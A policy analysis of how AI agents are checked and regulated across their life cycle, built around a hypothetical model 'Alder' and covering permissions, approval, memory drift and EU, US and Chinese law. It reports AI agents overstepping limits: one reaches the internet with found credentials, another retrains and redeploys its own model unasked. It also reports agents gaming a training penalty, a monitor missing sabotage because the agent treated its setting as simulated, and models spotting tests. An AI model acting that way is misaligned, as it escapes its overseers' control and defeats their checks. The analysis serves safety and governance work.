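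Before Alder starts work, someone should also test what it can actually reach. They could try to open an outside website from Alder's machine and search the files for forgotten passwords. Mythos 5 got onto the internet with credentials it found during its task. Alder should also have a way to stop and call for help, which the early Opus 4.6 apparently lacked.

In the first month Alder merges 3,000 accounts, and staff who check them find no errors. By the rule of thumb used earlier for pilots, the true error rate is probably below about 0.1%. The retailer can reverse a wrong merge, so this is good enough to raise the daily limit. Permanent deletions should still require approval, because Alder may have made only a few dozen of them and a single bad one could erase the whole customer list. Widening access as evidence accumulates makes sense mainly for actions that can be undone.

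### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, opened for consultation on 14 September 2026, contains several of these rules. The company's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, called the draft a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes Microsoft's code in detail. Under the code, models that get access to a system should have only the privileges they need, and should show people any operation with lasting effects before running it. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping point, after which the model needs fresh authorisation. Text that a model reads in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems carries no authority by default, so an instruction hidden in a customer's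 record should not make the model export the database. A model must never resist shutdown or hide its actions from auditors, and it should fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code.

The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other models the company uses or hosts. Microsoft is not yet training models on the draft, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

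The experiment with scope reminders suggests that even a model trained on these rules might not follow them reliably. The retailer's database should therefore refuse any permanent deletion that lacks an approval code, regardless of Alder's decision. Training still helps in cases that nobody thought to put on the list. For example, if the internet connection is open by mistake, the only remaining protection may be a model that detects the mistake and stops.

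### Will people read what they approve?

Someone who approves hundreds of requests a day will soon stop reading them. Suppose Alder takes 2,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take almost 17 hours. If only 20 are irreversible and an employee checks just those, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. Some products already limit approval this way. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages files, says that sensitive actions need the user's explicit approval.

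How carefully the reviewer reads requests makes a large difference. If one in 200 of those irreversible requests is harmful, Alder makes a harmful request every ten days on average. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets one through about every 100 days, while a reviewer who catches 10% does so about every 11 days, which is hardly better than having no reviewer.

An agent's explanation can mislead even a careful reviewer. When Anthropic tested monitoring software that looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A person could make the same mistake. The approval screen should therefore show the exact command and the database's count of the records it would affect, with Alder's reasons underneath. The retailer can also occasionally insert an obviously bad request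 to see whether anyone rejects it.

### Small permissions that add up

Checking permissions one at a time misses risks that come from combining them. For example, it is reasonable to let an agent read customer records or email suppliers, but an agent with both permissions can send the customer list to a stranger. Just 12 permissions make 66 possible pairs.

The Mythos 5 incident was largely a series of small steps. In one replay, Anthropic's researchers asked the model why it was continuing if its target might be real. It answered, in part, that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act. A person approving each step separately might have accepted the same excuse.

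When anyone asks for a new permission, the retailer should therefore consider the worst thing Alder could do with all its permissions combined, including the new one. The retailer can also split the work between agents, so that the one that reads customer records cannot send messages outside the company. Permissions should expire unless someone renews them, because people rarely remember to remove unused access.

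All of this takes time, and a company that requires approval for every action may lose most of the benefit of having an agent. So it has reason to make more actions reversible with backups and delays, which can reduce the risk without slowing the agent down much.

### Who should carry the duty?

Tarnbeck may never learn that the retailer gave Alder an administrator's password. In such cases the operator, the business that builds a product or service on someone else's model, decides what access the model gets. As Hennis explains, Microsoft's draft makes operators responsible for using its models appropriately. Microsoft's existing terms also require customers to put technical and operational measures in place for their AI applications, including autonomous ones.

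This makes sense because only the retailer knows whether its backups work, who reads the logs and which records it could not replace, but it can't know how Alder behaves in thousands of other companies or how quickly Alder stops following a reminder about its limits. A small firm may have no security staff and will probably accept whatever settings it is offered.

Each party's duty should therefore match what it can know and control. The operator should decide which permissions to grant, and answer for that decision. Tarnbeck should test Alder with the kinds of tools its customers will use and publish the results, including the failures. It should also supply Alder with narrow permissions by default, working logs and a requirement for approval before irreversible actions, so that a careless customer gets a reasonably safe set-up and can loosen it only deliberately.

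During its own tests and internal use, Tarnbeck is also the operator and should carry the whole duty, even if a contractor built the test. Anthropic took roughly this approach after the break-ins, handling the fixes as if it alone were responsible. If Tarnbeck publishes the weights, anyone running the model can change its default settings, so precaution depends more on operators and on the systems that agents act on. PyPI, for instance, automatically removed the malicious package, but only after 15 systems had installed it.

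A regulator could not review every retailer's list of permissions and would learn little from most of them. It could reasonably require outside approval for the few kinds of access where one mistake might be disastrous, such as control of a power grid or the ability to move very large sums between banks. For everything else, an operator should keep a current list of what its agent can do, with the name of the person who approved it, and show this record to an inspector on request.

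## Do stage-based checks still work when models keep learning?

Stage-based checks rely on customers using the same finished model that testers examined. But if the version of Alder that plans nurses' shifts in August behaves differently from the one Tarnbeck tested before the December launch, the test results no longer describe the model in use.

A model in use can differ from the tested version in several ways. The developer may replace it with a new version every few months, or keep adjusting its weights based on how customers respond. An agent may keep a memory outside the weights that carries information between sessions. It may also run for weeks, changing its own instructions or tools.

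### Which of these are already in use?

| Change after testing | In use by late 2026 | Still mainly research |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent new versions | Standard practice | – |
| Weights updated from live use | Cursor's coding model | Models that set their own training tasks |
| Memory outside the weights | Claude, OpenClaw and other agents | – |
| Long-running agents that change themselves | Agents that run indefinitely and write their own notes | Agents that retrain their own model or rewrite their own software |

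Cursor, which makes programming software, updates its Composer model from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs automatic tests and deploys the new version, all in about five hours. Daily Dose of DS dates this description to March 2026. Strictly speaking, Composer doesn't learn continuously, because Cursor makes a series of quick releases and tests each one. But a safety study that takes weeks can't fit into a five-hour cycle.

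Memory is more common. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how Claude decides what to remember and how a process called "dreaming" later reorganises its notes and corrects mistakes. The notes sit in separate storage and the weights stay the same (杨, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, 2026). While playing a Pokémon game, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap. Dreaming compared the note with the original log and corrected the note.

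Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for customers, covers agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. Agents that retrain themselves have so far appeared mainly in experiments. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported an experiment in which the same open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix this. Without being told to train anything, the agent fine-tuned the shared model and replaced the original with the new version, which also changed every future copy of the agent. It had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when the application had an obvious fix.

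### How learning changes safety

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless, because it may disturb weights that the refusals depend on. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues found the same problem in models that train themselves. They trained small models for 200 steps on programming problems that the models invented and solved themselves, and measured every ten steps how safely the models handled harmful requests. Safety declined gradually throughout. A separate agent that operated a computer avoided phishing sites before its self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

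Live training can also teach bad habits. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by sending broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, which Cursor noticed through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to fool real users than to game a simulated score, so each trick soon becomes a bug report. That is true of faults that annoy people, but users rated GPT-4o's flattering answers highly, so their feedback rewarded the flattery.

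Memory can change a model's behavior substantially without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary software problems and let it record the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code with those notes in view. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The test covered one model and one kind of agent, so the size of the drop may not carry over to others.

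In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which an action had earned good feedback, then gave agents a case where that action was wrong. Several leading models repeated the action in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent advised a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents would make this mistake in ordinary use.

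The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents given only harmless memories. The researchers first ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its violations increased over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive. Comparing only the first assistant's earlier and later violations would have wrongly attributed the effect of the more sensitive emails to memory.

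The researchers therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. In one simulation, an office assistant handled about 4,000 interactions for a medical practice. After every 200 interactions, they copied its memory and asked the same 40 questions without letting the assistant store anything new. They counted an unsafe answer as a failure only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. For example, an assistant might answer one diabetic patient with details from another patient's records.

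On simulated data, failure rates rose to roughly 30–50% for designs that searched widely through old memories, but stayed at about 10–20% for a design that used only recent memories. The researchers had picked questions that caused trouble in a pilot. Failure rates were lower on a random sample of questions, but rose in the same way.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent platform, SecLaw, with up to 20,000 tokens of routine programming notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords more often as the notes accumulated, and none of them flagged the problem.

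### How Alder could drift without a release

Suppose the hospitals require at least 11 hours between a nurse's shifts, and a planner has to approve any exception. In April they test Alder on 200 old rotas, starting it with an empty memory. It flags every exception for approval, so they let it start work.

On 3 June, during an outbreak, a planner approves a nine-hour gap. Alder notes that Ward 4 accepted a short gap and that the ward manager was pleased. Two more exceptions follow that month. When Alder tidies its notes, it merges the three into one line saying that short gaps are acceptable on understaffed wards. In July it schedules a nine-hour gap without asking, on a night when the ward is fully staffed. Nobody complains, so Alder records another success, and by August it schedules a gap like this every week without asking.

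Alder still has the weights, permissions and written instructions it had in April, and Tarnbeck has released nothing since. Each note looked reasonable when Alder wrote it. Repeating the April test would reveal nothing either, because it starts with an empty memory.

### When to test again

The simplest remedy is to repeat the tests on a schedule, using a copy of the agent's real memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and treats that figure as a rough order of magnitude. A busy agent could reach it in a day, while a quiet one might take a year, so it makes more sense to schedule tests by amount of use than by date.

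Testing costs more because every customer's agent has a different memory. If a test costs $100 and Tarnbeck has 5,000 business customers, testing every agent monthly would cost $6 million a year. Tarnbeck could test a sample, but the hospitals would have to run their own tests, or at least allow them, because Alder's memory contains staff records. The agent may also recognise a simulated test. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* reports that Cursor's model sometimes did so in training.

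Alternatively, the hospitals could repeat the tests after a defined change, such as new weights, a new tool, edited instructions or a doubling of the memory. An agent that rarely changes would then need fewer tests. But an agent may drift without any single change large enough to notice, and a developer can keep each update just below the threshold for retesting.

Suppose a model gets new weights every five hours, and each update lowers its refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 harmful requests can't reliably detect a difference that small, so every update passes when testers compare it with the one before. After 30 days and 144 updates, the refusal rate has fallen by over 14 points. Comparing each update with the version testers originally approved would reveal the decline within a few days. The limit on how far the refusal rate can fall should therefore apply to the total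 change since approval.

Someone also has to know that the model has changed. In Irregular's experiment, the agent replaced the model as part of a routine repair, and a company that relied on staff to report new versions might have missed it. A company should make it technically impossible for an agent to deploy new weights without separate approval.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

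This would suit a product like Composer. A regulator could approve frequent updates to its programming skill, provided that its refusal rate stayed within one percentage point of the approved version's and that Cursor restored the approved version if the rate moved further. The developer would do more work at the start and much less afterwards.

The weakness is that someone has to predict which changes matter. This is easier for a device that looks for tumours in scans, which has one use and a measurable error rate, than for Alder, which has thousands of uses. A plan written in November would probably have limited Alder's willingness to help hackers and left out rest periods for nurses. Customers can fill some of these gaps by setting limits for their own uses.

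*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a related system in which a signed file records a model's test results, unresolved problems, access limits and the date its approval expires. The expiry date is the most useful part for a drifting agent, because it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. However, the experiments used single questions without tools or conversation history, so they don't show how well the system would control an agent that runs for weeks.

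### One safety argument or several?

In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticised how AI researchers divide up safety cases. Many build the case around the decision to release a model, and some propose separate cases for parts of the development process, such as pre-training. The paper argues that this splits one continuous argument into pieces and neglects the connections between them.

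The hospitals' problem lies in one of those connections. Tarnbeck's case for launching Alder depended on Alder following instructions, and the hospitals' case for giving it access to the staffing system depended on Tarnbeck's case. Neither case covered how months of stored notes might affect that behaviour.

A regulator still has to decide about a training run before it knows how customers will use the model. But the developer can keep one argument and update it before each decision. If it learns that the model has memory, for example, it also revisits the conclusions that assumed the model had none. Updating the argument takes staff time for as long as the model is in use. It can also turn into what the paper calls "paper safety", where a company keeps its documents in order but learns nothing from them.

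### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that regulation focus mainly on the company. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The regulator would look at how the company trains, tests, protects and uses all its models.

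They compare AI developers with banks. A model that changes every five hours is more like a bank's product than a medicine. A medicine that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

Continual learning also makes compute thresholds harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model that learns during use is still in training. If so, all the computation used to serve customers might count toward the threshold, and heavy use alone could push a modest model over it. A rule based on spending avoids this question.

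But regulating companies requires permanent supervision by inspectors who understand what they see. It may also miss the company that makes the changes. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A firm that starts from someone else's weights can spend far less than $1 billion and still alter a model several times a day. The hospitals whose notes caused Alder's drift don't develop AI.

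Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly propose which companies to supervise. They leave open what those companies would have to do, and they accept that rules about models and uses still have a role. A supervised developer would still need to retest its models after a set amount of use, compare the results with those of the approved version, and tell customers how memory affects its models. Smaller firms that update weights from live use should have the same testing duties, however much they spend.

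### What can a rollback restore?

If the hospitals discover the short gaps on 12 August, they have to repair the memory. Asking Tarnbeck for last winter's version of Alder won't help, because that version would read the same notes.

The hospitals could restore a copy from before 3 June. If Alder writes 20 notes a day, that would delete about 1,400 of them, including notes on nurses' childcare arrangements and new ward rules. They could instead delete only the bad note, but Alder may have copied it into summaries or passed it to another agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called MemoryDojo that tracks a stored item and everything derived from it. The hospitals could track the bad note in the same way if Alder labelled each note with its sources.

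Erasing an agent's whole memory is sometimes better than leaving it alone. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The paper also quotes a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers pay more attention to accumulating information than to recovering it or giving it up.

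Deleting notes isn't enough if the agent has already trained on them. In Irregular's experiments, a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source. The company would then have to restore the old weights and clean up the memory in every service that used them.

It is easier to control what goes into the memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as a separate security boundary, with rules for writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting it. The hospitals could let Alder record nurses' preferences but not exceptions to safety rules. They could also save a copy of the memory every night and keep the original logs where Alder can't edit them. Telling Alder to be careful would be simpler, but Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *MemEvoBench* that fixed instructions in the prompt did not adequately protect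 agents from misleading memories.

Software can also screen memories as the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught about 97–98% of the failures before the agent answered, but judging by their scores, roughly half its alarms were false. This many false alarms would be tolerable if each one only made Alder answer without its memory, but tiresome if a planner had to investigate them all.

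The hospitals can correct next week's rota, but nurses have already worked the earlier shifts Alder scheduled with too little rest, and patients may have suffered from their mistakes. The staffing system, like the retailer's database, should enforce the approval rule itself, regardless of what is in Alder's memory.

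## At which stage do existing laws apply?

Suppose Tarnbeck trains Alder in California with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, has offices in New York and Illinois, sells to European customers and earned more than $500 million last year. Three state laws and the EU AI Act then cover Alder, each at different points in its life. The US government also invites developers to submit their strongest models for review. If Tarnbeck offered Alder to the public in China, it would also have to satisfy Chinese rules. None of these rules requires Tarnbeck to get permission before training Alder.

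### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Tarnbeck reserves its computing power in advance, so it would already know in January that Alder would cross the threshold. Even if Tarnbeck waited until that happened, a 90-day run at a steady pace would cross it after three days, so the notice would still arrive long before Alder was finished. The Commission can use the notice to prepare, but it cannot refuse the run.

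Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Most of these duties depend on "placing on the market", which means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Providing access through an API or a free download counts.

The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But a provider must also assess risks that arise during development. So if Tarnbeck intends to sell Alder in Europe, it has to consider what could go wrong before it does. It may have very few obligations to the Commission if it never offers Alder there.

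A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the earlier stages more fully. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at points they set in advance, for instance after a certain amount of computation or when more people get access. They also agree to complete a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market, and to continue developing, releasing or using it only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable.

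The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but only if the model poses no systemic risk, so publishing Alder's weights would not exempt Tarnbeck. The Code's security commitment, however, ends once anyone can download the weights, because they can no longer be stolen.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's power to enforce them to begin on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that power would be of little use once Alder's weights were public.

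### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

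SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the computation a developer intends to use, so both laws apply to Tarnbeck from the first day of training in March. It also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out certain crimes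 or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

Both laws leave it to the developer to decide, in its own framework, how much testing is enough and how safe a model must be, and then require it to follow that framework. In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

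Large developers must separately send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but need the state's agreement to do so in New York. Tarnbeck's engineers use Alder for about six weeks before any outsider does, so the state could receive the first summary after thirty security firms already have the model.

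Tarnbeck's next duty is to publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, when it "deploys" Alder. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. The thirty security firms will use Alder to repair software, so the report is due by mid-October.

Tarnbeck may not need to issue another report when it publishes Alder's weights the following summer. The laws require one when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If the weights are the same ones Tarnbeck has hosted since December, Alder is neither new nor substantially modified. Tarnbeck's framework should still prompt a review, because it has to cover decisions to deploy. But read literally, the laws require less public reporting for the one release that Tarnbeck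 cannot reverse than for a substantial upgrade to the hosted model.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A company could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a powerful model, use it only internally and earn almost nothing. The company would then not have to provide a framework or internal-use summaries, even though outsiders would know less about it than about a company that sells products.

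New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the law names no safety grounds on which the state could refuse the statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state can add reporting requirements later.

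The law firm Latham & Watkins describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers' compliance. The table compares the three laws. Its Illinois entries are based on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and a summary from the software supplier Carahsoft.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
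| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

An annual audit may come too late to affect a particular release. Alder goes from the start of training to public launch in nine months, so the whole process could fall between two audits. The audits are more useful for finding lasting faults in how a company works, such as a misuse filter that nobody has checked.

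Congress may replace some of these rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found in June that the frontier rules in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follow the three state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

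### What counts as an incident?

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights and a model's escape from control, but only if they result in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

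If a thief copies Alder's weights in August and nobody gets hurt, neither law requires Tarnbeck to report the theft. By the time an injury triggers the duty to report, the thief may have had the model for a year. The EU's Code is stricter, asking signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the loss of its weights, within five days.

The Hugging Face breach shows a similar gap. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the state laws do not cover the breach. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but a state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in particular, and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

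A better definition of a reportable incident would include any theft of frontier model weights and any case in which a model breaks into another organisation's systems, even if no one is hurt. Reports are most useful before anyone is hurt, while the developer can still repair its defences and warn others.

### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A developer can therefore train a model and use it for its own research without being subject to them.

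A service offered to the public that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider has to file details of its algorithms with the regulator. In practice, the regulator reviews a generative AI service before launch and can keep it off the market. This is closer to prior approval than anything in the American laws, but much of the review concerns prohibited political and social content, so a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking into networks.

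Once the service is running, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with visible notices for users and hidden marks in the files.

Publishing a model's weights is not in itself a service to the public. These rules applied when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model, but publishing the weights later probably added few duties. Anyone who uses those weights to build a public app for Chinese users takes on the duties for that app.

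### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

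The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

The 30 days end at the limited release, not the public launch. Alder goes to its first partners in mid-October, so the government could have it from mid-September, about two and a half months before the public. By then, Tarnbeck's engineers would already have been using it for two weeks.

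The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order mentions neither open-weight models nor a duty to report incidents.

### What the press has reported about the framework

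The White House presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The public knows about it largely from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from the day of the presentation, reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. One source later told Axios that the definition amounts to telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

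Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release. Testing a near-final model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on a bad one. This advice is also hard to reconcile with the order, which puts the review before the release to partners.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials have defended the secrecy on national security grounds and because the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction is sensible because publishing the hacking tests could help a developer train for them, while publishing the deadlines and the rules for handling models would mostly help companies comply.

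One source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present. Smaller laboratories worry that the framework will favour closed models with apparent government approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from the left and right want the framework published.

Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and MacCarthy argues that any company that refuses to cooperate faces the threat of export controls. Developers have reason to take that threat seriously, since the government has already used those controls against Fable 5. But a company that declines a review breaks no law, and the government would need another legal basis to stop the release.

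### Why does the framework leave out open weights?

The exemption appears only in press accounts. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published by POLITICO, attributes it to three people familiar with the policy. According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American reports, says that open models could face review after a jump in capability.

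One explanation is that open models are less capable, and Dahlkamp and colleagues note that they do not yet match the best American products. This is a good reason to set a capability threshold, but an exemption would then affect only the open models strong enough to cross it, which are the ones that most need review.

A second explanation is jurisdiction. The framework depends on companies wanting the government's approval, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is right about Moonshot and Alibaba, which develop those models, but the argument does not apply to American developers.

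MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported rule, the government could have reviewed 1.1 but would not review 1.2, even though Meta could withdraw only 1.1.

The remaining explanation is competition. MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American-made open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

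This is the strongest of the three, since a small laboratory may not have the staff for a secret review that its larger rivals helped to shape. But free tests and published rules would ease that burden, as they would under a licensing scheme. A 30-day delay is also short for an irreversible decision.

The exemption may not help American companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. MacCarthy says the United States gives up a bargaining position with China by not requiring safety review for access to the American market.

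### Which duties apply at which stage?

The table combines these rules. Brackets mark voluntary measures, including the EU's Code of Practice. In the three states, developers largely write their own standards for testing and safeguards.

| Stage | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | US federal order and framework | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reporting, if the model will cross the threshold | Reporting: disclosure statement in New York and Illinois | None | None |
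| Training | Reporting (testing, safeguards) | Reporting, safeguards | (Reporting, testing) | Safeguards for training data, if the model will serve the public |
| Internal use | (Testing, safeguards) | Reporting, testing, safeguards | None | None |
| Limited release | Reporting, testing, safeguards, power to block | Reporting, testing, safeguards | (Testing, for closed models) | None, unless the public has access |
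| Public release as a hosted model | Reporting, testing, safeguards, power to block | Reporting, testing, safeguards | (Testing, for closed models) | Reporting, testing, safeguards, power to block |
| Open-weight release | Reporting, testing, safeguards, power to block | The same as above for a new model; perhaps no new report for one already on offer | Reportedly exempt | None for publication alone |
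| Incident | Reporting, power to block | Reporting | No public process | Reporting, power to block |

Most of the duties apply at or around release to outsiders. Reporting is the most common duty, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. No regulator in the table has a clear power to stop a training run or a developer's own use of a model on safety grounds.

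None of these rules for models is triggered by a new tool, a wider permission or a growing memory alone. A state transparency report is due after a "substantial" modification, and the developer's own framework explains what counts as one. The hospitals' version of Alder could change gradually for months without anyone having to file a report. The EU's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI may cover some agents, but they apply based on the agent's purpose, not how much it can change.

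### Do the duties follow irreversibility?

If legislators had based duties on irreversibility, they would have imposed the heaviest ones on publishing weights. They would also have required developers to report stolen weights immediately and to have strong evidence before letting a model work on its successor. The EU comes closest, because its exception for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk and its Code covers stolen weights. But it does not clearly require more evidence before publishing weights than before a hosted launch. The American states may require less, and the federal framework reportedly requires nothing.

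Jurisdiction is a better explanation than reversibility for why legal duties cluster at launch. The EU regulates its market, China regulates services offered to its public, and New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A launch is often the first event that brings a foreign developer within a government's reach.

Ease of enforcement matters too. Anyone can see that a company has launched a model, and a regulator can check a count of operations against electricity bills and chip purchases. Internal use is much harder to observe. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes a similar point about published weights, which governments can influence only at certain chokepoints. Yet the states created duties for internal use, so ease of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation. Legislators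 were apparently worried enough about that stage to accept reports they would struggle to verify.

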